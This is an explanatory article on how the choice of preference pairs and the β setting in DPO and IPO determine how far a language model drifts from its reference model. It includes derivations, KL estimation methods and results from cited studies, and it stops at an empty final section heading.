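# How the choice of preference data controls how far a language model moves from its starting point

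## Background: preference pairs, the reference model and the meaning of drift

Preference training is one of the last stages in building a language model for a chat assistant. The model can already write fluently and follow instructions. Developers take pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked better, and adjust the model so that the better response becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Each adjustment also moves the model away from its starting point. Some of that movement is intended, but developers usually want to keep most of the original model, including its knowledge, coding skill and conversational style. How far the model moves depends partly on the training algorithm's settings and partly on which pairs developers use.

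### The model before preference training

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens, so for a given prompt the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. Researchers call the model in training a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and write π(y|x) for the probability of response y to prompt x.

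Before preference training, a language model goes through two stages. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it to reproduce given responses to prompts. A frozen copy of the resulting model, written ref(y|x) below, serves as the *reference model*. Researchers measure how far preference training moves the model from this copy.

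Here, "base model" means this reference model. Elsewhere it often means a model with pretraining only, and some papers use it both ways. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase in one experiment for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and in another for Pythia-2.8B, which has only been pretrained. A policy can be very close to an instruction-tuned reference and still be far from the pretrained model that the reference was built on.

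A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses, the chosen and the rejected. The chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one. People labeled the early datasets, but most newer ones use labels from a strong model, according to Lambert's *Lecture 6*, part of a course on post-training. A response is *on-policy* if it was sampled from the current version of the model in training (the policy), and *off-policy* if it came from another model, a person or an older copy. A pair written by the reference model is on-policy at the first step, when the policy and the reference are identical, and becomes a little less so after every update.

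### From choices to rewards, and from rewards to a policy

Most preference methods rest on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It gives every response a hidden score, its reward r, and sets the probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 at

P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards give even odds. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap counts, so adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing. The model is also a simplification. It has no outcome for a tie, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, point out, and it rules out circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

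In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs. They then train the policy to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ ref)

over responses that the policy itself samples. The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of the distance between policy and reference. The coefficient β (beta) is the price of moving away.

This problem has an exact solution, and the route to it is short. The KL term is the average of log(π/ref), so the objective is the average of r − β log(π/ref). Dividing by −β turns it into something to minimise: the average of log[π / (ref · exp(r/β))]. The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, since it does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), makes it one. What remains is the KL divergence between π and that new distribution, plus a term that π cannot affect. A KL divergence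 reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is

π_opt(y|x) = ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β). Take two responses that the reference makes equally likely, with rewards one point apart. At β = 1, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward response 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A response that has zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores all lie between −R and R, the RLHF policy's divergence from the reference cannot exceed 2R/β.

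### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), gets rid of the separate reward model by running that solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π_opt(y|x) / ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the Z term is identical in both, so it cancels. It remains to put the policy in training in place of the optimal one, and to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response c and a rejected response r, that means minimising

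loss = −log σ(m), with m = β log[π(c)/ref(c)] − β log[π(r)/ref(r)]

The *implicit reward margin* m is β times the amount by which training has widened the log-probability gap between the chosen and the rejected response. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so m is zero for every pair and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Each step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β · σ(−m). This weight starts at half of β, shrinks as the margin grows, and is less than 1% of β at m = 5.

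With β = 0.1, a margin of 2 means the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. This growth is spread over a few hundred tokens, so the average change per token is small.

DPO takes little compute and is still in use. Lambert lists Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, among the models trained with it or a closely related method, but judges that most large labs get higher peak performance with other methods.

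DPO and RLHF share a derivation, but they are equivalent only if the implicit reward is right for every response, including those that no pair contains. Song and colleagues call that condition unrealistic. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and derives the policy that the DPO loss leads to, which is the reference model reweighted by how much more common a response is among the chosen than among the rejected. The pairs take the place of the reward, so the choice of pairs strongly affects where the policy ends up.

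### Measuring the distance

KL divergence comes in two directions, and they measure different things.

reverse KL = the average, over responses drawn from π, of log[π(y|x) / ref(y|x)]

forward KL = the average, over responses drawn from ref, of log[ref(y|x) / π(y|x)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Both are zero when policy and reference agree exactly. RLHF penalises the reverse kind.

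Suppose the reference answers a question in style A half the time and in style B half the time, and the trained policy uses A 99% of the time. The reverse KL is 0.64 nats and the forward KL is 1.61. If the policy stops using B altogether, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while the forward KL goes to infinity. Reverse KL is large when the policy produces outputs the reference would rarely produce. It is fairly insensitive to outputs the policy has stopped producing, so it is a poor measure of what a model has lost.

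Both kinds can refer to a token or to a whole response. The log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens, so the divergence per response is the sum of the per-token divergences along the sampled text. At 0.08 nats per token, a 200-token response comes to 16 nats. The policy then gives a typical token it samples about 8% more probability than the reference does, and a typical whole response nearly nine million times as much. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without the response length. A policy that starts writing longer answers can show a higher divergence per response with no change per token.

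The divergence per response can't be computed exactly because that would require summing over every possible text. The standard estimate is the average log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, taken over responses sampled from the policy. It is correct on average but noisy, and with few samples it can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) proposes a popular alternative, which is to average q − 1 − log q, where q is the reference model's probability for a response divided by the policy's. This is never negative and has the same expected value. In Schulman's test on two nearly identical normal distributions, it reduced the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate from 20 times the true divergence to 1.4 times.

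Schulman's repair works less well once the policy has moved some distance from the reference. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, used DPO to make a GPT-2 model tuned on film reviews write positive ones. The reverse KL came to 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the plain average had a standard deviation of 0.16, whereas Schulman's version, applied to whole responses, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The policy occasionally still wrote a negative review of the kind the reference had often written, and the ratio q became very large. Their own method computes the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each token of a sampled response and sums the results. The estimate cannot be negative, and the method cut the standard deviation to 0.11.

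When estimating KL divergence, which model wrote the text matters more than the formula. Reverse KL needs fresh samples from the current policy, while forward KL can use one batch of samples from the reference model throughout training because the reference is frozen. If some other model wrote the chosen responses in a dataset, applying the same formula to them gives a number that looks like a KL divergence but estimates neither kind, according to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*.

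Penalising the divergence during training is even harder than measuring it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that a correct estimate can still push the model in the wrong direction. If developers add the plain log-ratio to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, its average gradient is zero, so the penalty only adds noise, whatever the value of β. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems this way, training became unstable at several values of β. The pressure to stay near the reference model may therefore be quite different in two runs that both use β = 0.1.

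### Why a growing margin is not the same as drift

Training software for DPO typically plots the implicit reward margin, but this curve does not measure how far the model has moved from the reference model. For each pair, the loss depends only on the gap between two log-probabilities, so the model can change in other ways without affecting the loss.

*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The reference model assigns probability 0.02 to the chosen response and 0.01 to the rejected one, β is 1, and the training target gives the label a 10/11 probability of being correct. The loss is then lowest when the chosen response is exactly 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Both probabilities can rise or fall together to reach that ratio. (For the case where both fall, the paper prints 0.0002 as the probability of the rejected response, but a ratio of 20 requires 0.00005.)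 The table adds the resulting divergences and a further case in which half of all the probability goes to a single odd response that the reference model would have produced once in a billion tries. In the other cases, the remaining responses keep their old proportions.

| Outcome | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
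| Both rise | 0.4 | 0.02 | 2.3 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Both fall | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 2.3 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Both fall, odd response takes half | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 2.3 | 9.7 | 0.76 |

The margin and the loss are identical in the last three rows. The reverse KL differs by a factor of more than 300.

Shifting the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same constant leaves the loss unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this *likelihood underdetermination* and trace it to the coverage of the pairs. If the part of the loss that keeps the policy near the reference covered all possible responses, the probability of every unlabelled response would stay in a fixed proportion to its reference probability. In practice it covers only the labelled pairs, so this constraint is lost. When both labelled responses lose probability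 (a fall in the chosen one is known as likelihood displacement), *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes the lost probability as moving to responses outside the data.

In the worst case, drift from the reference model has no limit. Song and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, where the reference model gives probability to only two. A DPO policy can match the true rewards of those two almost perfectly and still give some probability to the third, which makes its reverse KL infinite. Real models never give a response exactly zero probability, so the measurements Song and colleagues made are more informative than this example. They trained two Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. After DPO, the reverse KL per response was 44.9 nats for the smaller model and 69.0 for the larger, which is at least 0.85 nats per token. They then used the same pairs but added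 an explicit reverse-KL penalty, computed on fresh unlabelled samples from the policy. The reverse KL fell to 27.1 and 49.0 nats, and the summaries beat the comparison texts more often. About 40% of the smaller model's original drift and 29% of the larger model's had therefore not improved the summaries.

Lambert describes the final KL of a DPO run as static, fixed by the dataset and β, which is true at the exact minimum of an idealised loss. In a real run, the data mix strongly influences drift, but the number of passes over the data also matters. When Song and colleagues trained for five passes, overfitting moved the DPO policy further from the reference, and the added penalty limited this movement.

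### Three senses of drift

In the simplest sense, drift is a change in the model's output probabilities on the training prompts. Most published KL figures measure something close to this. For example, Chen and colleagues estimate KL from 256 policy samples on test prompts of the same kind as the training prompts.

Training also changes output probabilities on prompts unlike any in the pairs. A model trained on pairs of summaries may answer coding questions differently, because the same parameters produce both its summaries and its coding answers. No pair directly constrains this change, and KL divergence measured on summarisation prompts does not include it.

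Drift can also mean a change in behaviour, which covers both capabilities (the tasks a model can do) and character (its tone, its honesty, what it refuses, the values it expresses). KL divergence weights such changes by probability, not importance. A model that now opens every response with "Certainly!", where the reference did so once in a thousand, has moved 6.9 nats without losing any skill. A model that used to split evenly between the right answer to a sum and one wrong answer, and now always gives the wrong one, has moved only 0.69 nats. KL is also an average, so a small value can hide large changes in individual responses. By a bound in Song and colleagues, a reverse KL of 0.1 nats leaves room for a response that now has a probability of 1% to have become some 22,000 times more likely than before. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise cautions that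 limiting reverse KL does not guarantee a limit on such ratios. How well KL predicts forgetting therefore needs to be tested.

When Song and colleagues applied DPO to the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, benchmark scores moved in different directions. The training data was UltraFeedback, a large set of chat preferences labelled by a model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares single answers with those of another model, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4%. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of two-turn conversation, the score fell from 8.10 to 7.75. Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) stayed at about 66%, and school mathematics (GSM8K) slipped from 74.9% to 73.6%. With the reverse-KL penalty added, MT-Bench held at 8.09, but GSM8K was still only 73.8%. Staying closer to the reference on chat prompts seems to have protected conversation but done little for mathematics, though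 GSM8K has only about 1,300 test questions and a one-point gap could be due to chance.

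## Predicting from the data how far training will push the model

The data and β together determine how far the policy has moved from the reference model at the minimum of the DPO loss. For a single pair, the minimum can be found with a few lines of algebra, and the result is a useful first estimate of how far the pair will move the policy. Extending this result to a whole dataset requires a stronger assumption, and real training runs usually stop well before they reach the minimum.

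### The target for one pair

Suppose many judges compare the same two responses, and the chosen one wins a fraction g of the time. In the other comparisons the label is reversed, which flips the sign of the implicit reward margin m. The average loss on the pair is

−g log σ(m) − (1 − g) log σ(−m)

Its slope with respect to m is σ(m) − g, so the loss is lowest where σ(m) = g, which means m = log(g/(1 − g)). The margin is β times the change in the log-ratio of the two responses, so

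shift = log[π(c)/π(r)] − log[ref(c)/ref(r)] = (1/β) · log(g/(1 − g))

Chen and colleagues take this formula from a theorem in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) and use it to explain why tied pairs hold a policy near its reference. At β = 0.1 it gives these targets:

| g | Margin m | Shift (nats) | Growth in the odds of chosen over rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
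| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 58 times |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 22.0 | 3.5 billion times |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 46.0 | 9 × 10¹⁹ times |

Halving β doubles every target shift. When the two responses are equally likely to be preferred, the target shift is zero, so the loss is lowest when the policy keeps the reference model's ratio between their probabilities.

The target change in the log-ratio between the chosen and rejected responses does not depend on their ratio under the reference. If the reference puts the chosen response 30 nats below the rejected one, which can easily happen with long responses, a pair with g = 0.9 narrows the gap only to 8 nats. The policy at the minimum still assigns the rejected response a higher probability.

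### When every label looks certain

Preference datasets usually contain each pair once, with one label. If no other pair contradicts that label, the training loss is the same as for a pair with g = 1, where log(g/(1 − g)) is infinite. The loss −log σ(m) keeps falling as m grows, without reaching a minimum.

This is the main argument against DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024). The penalty that β sets on moving away from the reference is finite and cannot offset an infinite reward, so the best policy gives the rejected response zero probability whether β is 0.01 or 100. The problem starts before g reaches 1, because log-odds grow steeply near certainty. Raising g from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much to the target as raising it from 50% to 91%.

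Small samples make preferences look more certain than they are. If a response truly wins 80% of comparisons, three independent judges will all favour it about half the time. With only one judge, the data always show one response winning 100% of the time, and one time in five it is the less preferred response. To show the effect, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a toy policy on three responses, with each pair compared once and one response winning both of its comparisons. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on that response at every β they tried.

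They think RLHF is less exposed to this problem. A reward model trained on the same labels would also need infinite rewards to fit them perfectly, but developers regularise reward models, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

In mathematics, a preference can be certain, because a correct answer is always better than an incorrect one. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that DPO is poorly suited to this case. Correct and incorrect solutions share many tokens, so pushing the probability of an incorrect solution towards zero can also lower the probability of the correct one.

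The alternative that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one:

loss = (shift − 1/(2β))²

Under IPO, each label has a finite target. (The IPO paper uses τ for β.) At β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, about the same as DPO's target when g is 0.62. When the labels on a pair are mixed, the target shrinks to (2g − 1)/(2β), so at the same β the four values of g in the table give 0, 1, 4 and 4.9 nats. Because the target is finite, a larger β does hold the policy closer to the starting model. In the toy experiment, IPO kept probability on all three responses when β was large.

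IPO limits the gap within each pair, but this does not necessarily limit drift. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO, like DPO, leaves the likelihoods underdetermined. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues concede this in an appendix, with an example in which the data cover only two of three possible responses and infinitely many policies minimise the IPO loss.

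### What holds the shift back in practice

DPO is still usable on datasets where many pairs have only one label, partly because training ends. At the first step, the gradient weight σ(−m), omitting the constant β, is one half for every pair, so a near-tie gets the same weight as an easy pair. As the model learns to separate a pair, that pair's weight drops to 0.27 at m = 1 and 0.12 at m = 2.

Progress towards the infinite target therefore becomes very slow. For one pair trained alone at a constant learning rate, the training time needed to reach a margin m is proportional to m + eᵐ − 1, assuming that the log-ratio responds to each gradient step in a fixed way. If a margin of 1 takes 100 steps, a margin of 2 takes about 310, a margin of 5 takes 5,600 and a margin of 10 takes 810,000. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) accordingly analyses DPO after a finite number of steps, while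 the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. For a pair with a single label, the formula for the target gives the direction in which training pushes the model, but how far the model moves depends a lot on the length of the run.

The fading weight also has a drawback, which is that it can fade before the policy ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. In their example, the reference puts the chosen response 3 nats below the rejected one, and training has narrowed the gap to 1 nat. With β = 1 the weight is already down to 0.12, though with β = 0.1 it would still be 0.45. They treat the reference as neutral on such pairs, which raised scores on chat benchmarks. But the early fading is useful for preserving the starting model,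 because it limits how far the policy moves on pairs where the reference disagrees with the data.

The rest of the dataset also limits how far training moves the model. All pairs share the same weights, so an update on one pair changes the margins of others. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) derives this effect for a simplified model in which only one weight matrix changes and the representations of the prompts stay fixed. Pair i's effect on pair j's margin is the product of three factors: pair i's current gradient weight, the similarity of the two prompts' representations, and how closely the two pairs' chosen-minus-rejected differences align. If those differences point in opposite directions, the pairs limit each other's margin growth.

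If a model can't distinguish between ten pairs, and eight are labelled one way and two the other, the margin in the majority direction grows until it reaches log 4, or 1.39. At that point each majority pair has a weight of 0.2 and each minority pair a weight of 0.8, so the pushes cancel because eight times 0.2 equals two times 0.8. Although each pair has only one label, together the ten behave like one pair with g = 0.8, and at β = 0.1 the shift stops at 13.9 nats.

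Near-ties can keep a policy from moving far in the same way. Their labels are nearly random, so the updates from many similar pairs largely cancel, even though each pair keeps a weight of about one half until training ends. Once the model has separated the easy pairs, ambiguous and mislabelled pairs have the largest weights. A large model trained on the same data many times can probably learn to tell similar pairs apart. The updates then cancel less, and training again pushes each pair toward its own infinite target.

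The cancellation also fails if the labels share a hidden pattern. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) used reference answers as the chosen responses and a model's own answers as the rejected ones. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the chosen ones mainly in length and wording. These pairs were tied on content, but every label favored the style of the reference answers, so plain DPO lowered the probability of correct answers because of their style and did not improve accuracy.

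To fix this, Yamamoto and Kawahara flip the labels on the style-only pairs and weight them so that the two groups' pushes on style cancel. With two pairs that differ in fact and three that differ only in style, each flipped pair gets a weight of 2/3. Accuracy then improved. The proof of exact cancellation holds only at the start of training, when all the gradient weights are equal, so they also limit how long they train.

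### From single pairs to the whole distribution

The single-pair formula gives the ratio of two responses. The reweighting result in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* covers the whole policy. For a given prompt, let p₊(y) be how often response y turns up as the chosen response and p₋(y) how often it turns up as the rejected one. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

π(y) = ref(y) · [p₊(y) / p₋(y)]^(1/β) / Z

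where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. A response that is equally common on both sides keeps its reference weight before normalisation. A response that appears only on the chosen side gets an infinite weight, which is the problem of certain labels again.

The theorem assumes that the data collector draws the chosen and the rejected response independently of each other. Under that assumption it follows quickly from the single-pair formula. The combination "y chosen, z rejected" has frequency p₊(y) · p₋(z), and the reverse has frequency p₊(z) · p₋(y). The first divided by the second is the odds g/(1 − g) for this comparison:

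g/(1 − g) = [p₊(y)/p₋(y)] / [p₊(z)/p₋(z)]

Substituting this into the formula for the shift gives the ratio for every pair of responses, and these ratios are all consistent with the single policy above.

The proof does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, but Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that independent draws always produce preferences of that form, with log(p₊/p₋) as the reward. They point out that developers can get independent draws by taking chosen responses from a "good" generator and rejected ones from a separate "bad" generator.

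In many datasets, one model instead writes both responses and a judge picks the better one, so whether a response is chosen depends on which response it was compared with. The theorem's prediction can then be far off. Suppose the data only compare responses a and b, and a wins 90% of the time. Then p₊/p₋ is 9 for a and 1/9 for b, and at β = 0.1 the theorem predicts a shift of 43.9 nats, whereas the exact answer, from the single-pair formula, is 22.0.

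Without independence, there may be no policy that matches every comparison. Pukdee and colleagues show that fitting a Bradley–Terry model then yields a compromise that weights each comparison by how often it appears. A policy with too few adjustable parameters also forces a compromise. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) trains such a policy on three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. DPO gave the best response a probability of 48% when the data contained equal numbers of each comparison, but 21%, less than either of the other responses, when the numbers were unequal.

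IPO is easier to predict. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses an explicit formula for the optimal policy in terms of the preference probabilities, the sampling distribution and the reference model. IPO's optimum reweights each response's reference probability by exp(average win rate/β), where the average win rate is measured against responses drawn from the sampling distribution. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the log probability ratio between two responses can shift by at most 1/β from the reference, or 10 nats at β = 0.1.

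Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, use a closely related formula in reverse. Given the policy a developer wants and a reference model that writes the chosen responses, they solve for the distribution of rejected responses that would make DPO produce that policy. This distribution is proportional to ref · (ref/target)^β. In a small synthetic test, DPO did converge on the intended policy. Because of the exponent β, small differences in the data can have large effects. At β = 0.1, training doubles the weight of a response that is only 7% rarer on the rejected side than on the chosen side.

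### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three types of response, A, B and C, which the reference model produces with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The developer sets β to 0.5 and draws chosen and rejected responses independently.

In a dataset of clear pairs, the chosen responses are A, B and C in proportions 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the rejected ones in proportions 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The ratios p₊/p₋ are 1/3, 1 and 3. Raising them to the power 1/β = 2 gives 1/9, 1 and 9. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.067, 0.3 and 0.9, and dividing by their sum of 1.267 gives the new policy.

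In a dataset of near-ties, the proportions are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35 for the chosen responses and 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 for the rejected ones. The squared ratios are only 0.73, 1 and 1.36.

| | A | B | C | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 |
| After clear pairs | 0.053 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 1.21 |
| After near-ties | 0.503 | 0.342 | 0.155 | 0.024 |

C beats A 90% of the time in the clear pairs and 58% of the time in the near-ties. The clear pairs produce about 50 times as much drift. For small shifts, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift, so a modest reduction in the log-odds can greatly reduce drift. B is equally common among chosen and rejected responses in both datasets, but its probability still changes because the three probabilities must sum to one.

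The advantage of near-ties depends heavily on β, because when β is low, even a slight but consistent preference in the labels is enough to move the policy a long way. At β = 0.1, the same near-ties would raise C to 0.52 and produce 0.69 nats of drift. The clear pairs would produce 2.30 nats, which is about the maximum in that direction because C would already have nearly all the probability. The clear pairs would therefore produce about 3 times as much drift as the near-ties, down from 50 times.

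A rougher estimate uses only the gain in reward. The optimal policy scores at least as well as the reference on the RLHF objective, so its reverse KL is at most its gain in reward divided by β. Yamamoto and Kawahara cite this bound to argue that the danger to a model's stored knowledge comes from training far past the optimum. For the clear pairs, with log(p₊/p₋) as the reward, the bound is 2.5 nats, about twice the true KL.

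The theorem is harder to apply to a real dataset than to the example, because with one pair per prompt, nobody can estimate how common a particular 200-token response is among the preferred or the rejected responses. Developers have to group responses into types, such as by length, tone or quality score, and assume that the model generalises according to the same groupings. The theorem is better suited to ranking candidate datasets by how far they will move the model than to forecasting the KL divergence in nats.

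### How a shift spreads to other prompts

All these formulas treat each prompt separately, as though the policy had a separate parameter for every response to every prompt. In a real model the prompts share parameters, so two datasets with the same g on every pair can cause quite different amounts of drift, depending on whether their pairs push those parameters in the same direction or in conflicting directions.

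*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* analyzes this spread only for fixed representations, but full fine-tuning changes the representations too. The similarities between prompts are properties of the model and do not appear in the preference labels, so only a training run can show how far a set of chat pairs will move the answers to coding questions.

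## Choosing the quality gap: near-ties and easy pairs

Developers rarely know what share of judges would prefer the chosen response to the rejected one, but they can estimate the quality gap between the two and keep, drop or add pairs accordingly. In theory, near-ties keep a policy close to its reference model and easy pairs move it far. Chen and colleagues tested the claim about near-ties by measuring KL divergence, and largely confirmed it. Most other researchers studying the gap look for the pairs that give the best chat scores, and their recommendations conflict.

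### Measuring the gap

The easiest measure to compute is a difference in ratings. UltraFeedback includes a language model's score for every response, so *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. About half of the dataset's 61,000 pairs have a gap below 1.5 points. A separately trained reward model can also score both responses, but it sometimes gives the rejected response the higher score, which makes the gap negative.

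Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, rank preference pairs by DPO's implicit reward margin. They compute the margin for every pair in a dataset by comparing a preference-trained Llama-3 model with its reference model, then use the ranking to pick training pairs for a different model.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measure whether a model can learn a pair's preference from other pairs. They split the dataset in half at random, run DPO on each half, and compute each trained model's DPO loss on the other half. They repeat this for three random splits and call each pair's average loss its *validation loss*. A model that has learned nothing relevant to a pair still has the starting loss of 0.69 on it. A higher loss means training on the other pairs taught the model to prefer the rejected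 response.

These measures can rank the same pairs quite differently. When Gao and colleagues sorted pairs into three groups by validation loss, the groups overlapped heavily in both GPT-4 rating gap and reward-model gap. Pang and colleagues found better agreement, since the rating gap rose with a reward model's gap. They also report a positive correlation between the rating gap and validation loss, which would literally mean that clear-cut pairs are harder to learn, but they seem to mean that the two measures agree.

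Gao and colleagues' examples help explain the overlap. In the pairs that were easiest for a Mistral-7B model, the rejected response is written as an over-excited character who giggles and bounces, and the chosen response is plain. In one of the hardest pairs, the gushing response is the chosen one and the rejected response is just "Yes." A pair near the 60% mark involves a sum with a 15-digit answer, which the chosen response gets right and the rejected one gets wrong. Any rater who checked the arithmetic would see a very wide gap, but a 7B model can't learn to do such sums from other people's chat preferences. Validation loss measures how well the rest of the dataset predicts a label, so a "hard" pair isn't necessarily a near-tie.

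| Study | Measure of the gap | Pairs kept or added | Measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Translation metric, or DPO margin | Near-ties added to clear pairs | KL, task scores, margins |
| Gao and colleagues | Validation loss | Easiest half kept | Benchmark scores, margins |
| Pang and colleagues | Rating difference | DPO on easy pairs, SFT on near-ties | Benchmark scores, margins |
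| Qi and colleagues | Another model's implicit reward | Smallest tenth kept | Benchmark scores |

Developers commonly discard near-ties. Chen and colleagues point out that, for Llama 3, Meta ran DPO on pairs whose chosen response was labelled "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs with similar responses. The developers of Qwen2 also largely avoided near-ties by sampling several responses to each prompt and pairing the one the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest.

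### Adding near-ties to clear pairs

Chen and colleagues tested what this practice discards. For translation, they had BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual model, write 32 translations of each source sentence. They ranked these with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human one. The best and worst translations of a sentence became a clear pair. The two non-identical translations with the closest scores became a tied pair, with the marginally better one labelled as chosen. When they added the ties to the clear pairs, ties made up half of the training pairs. The Chinese–English data were much larger than the French–English data (roughly 16,000 against 800).

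For summarisation they used Pythia-2.8B and an existing set of Reddit summaries with human preferences, which has no quality scores. They ran DPO on the whole set and then treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie. This gave about 14,000 ties, between an eighth and a sixth of all pairs.

They trained on the clear pairs alone and on the clear pairs plus ties, using plain DPO at many values of β. The table shows some of the results. Translation scores are BLEURT, and summary scores are the percentage of wins against human-written summaries, as judged by a reward model.

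| Task | β | KL, clear only | KL, with ties | Score, clear only | Score, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 0.1 | 174.1 | 51.3 | 67.7 | 66.0 |
| Chinese–English | 0.5 | 51.0 | 15.5 | 66.5 | 66.4 |
| Chinese–English | 0.9 | 41.2 | 12.1 | 66.8 | 66.3 |
| French–English | 0.1 | 53.6 | 35.6 | 74.7 | 75.5 |
| French–English | 0.5 | 16.7 | 22.0 | 76.2 | 76.3 |
| French–English | 1.5 | 10.7 | 6.3 | 76.5 | 76.3 |
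| Summaries | 0.05 | 60.3 | 35.4 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Summaries | 0.1 | 26.8 | 17.2 | 62.5 | 57.4 |
| Summaries | 0.5 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 59.0 | 57.8 |

The ties lowered KL in 19 of the 22 β settings, across the three tasks, that have both kinds of run. The exceptions are French–English at 0.5 and 0.7 and summaries at 0.5, and they may be noise because Chen and colleagues ran each setting with only one random seed. In Chinese–English, the ties cut KL by a factor of 1.9 to 3.4 at every β. A pass over the larger dataset takes more training steps, so shorter training can't explain the smaller drift.

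They conclude that ties lower the score at nearly every level of KL. The evidence is strongest for summarization, where adding ties lowered the win rate by 1 to 7 points at all six values of β used both with and without ties. Each win rate rests on 256 comparisons and has a standard error of about 3 points, so the consistency is more convincing than any single difference. In French–English, runs with and without ties score about the same at moderate KL. In Chinese–English, the best score was 67.1 with clear pairs (leaving out the run at β = 0.1, whose score is misleading) and 66.6 with ties, from a starting point of 61.6. Eight of the ten Chinese–English runs with ties ended below 29 nats, where there is no run on clear pairs to compare them with, so for most of that range the data don't show whether ties lower the score.

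At β = 0.1, training on clear Chinese–English pairs made the model repeat itself. Its translations became three times as long as the human ones, and BLEU, a metric based on matching words and phrases, fell from 17.6 to 7.2. BLEURT did not penalize the repetition, and this run had the highest BLEURT score of all. With ties added at the same β, translations were only 16% longer than the human ones and BLEU rose to 20.3. For someone who wants to preserve a model, avoiding the repetition matters more than half a point of BLEURT.

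### Where the saved drift came from

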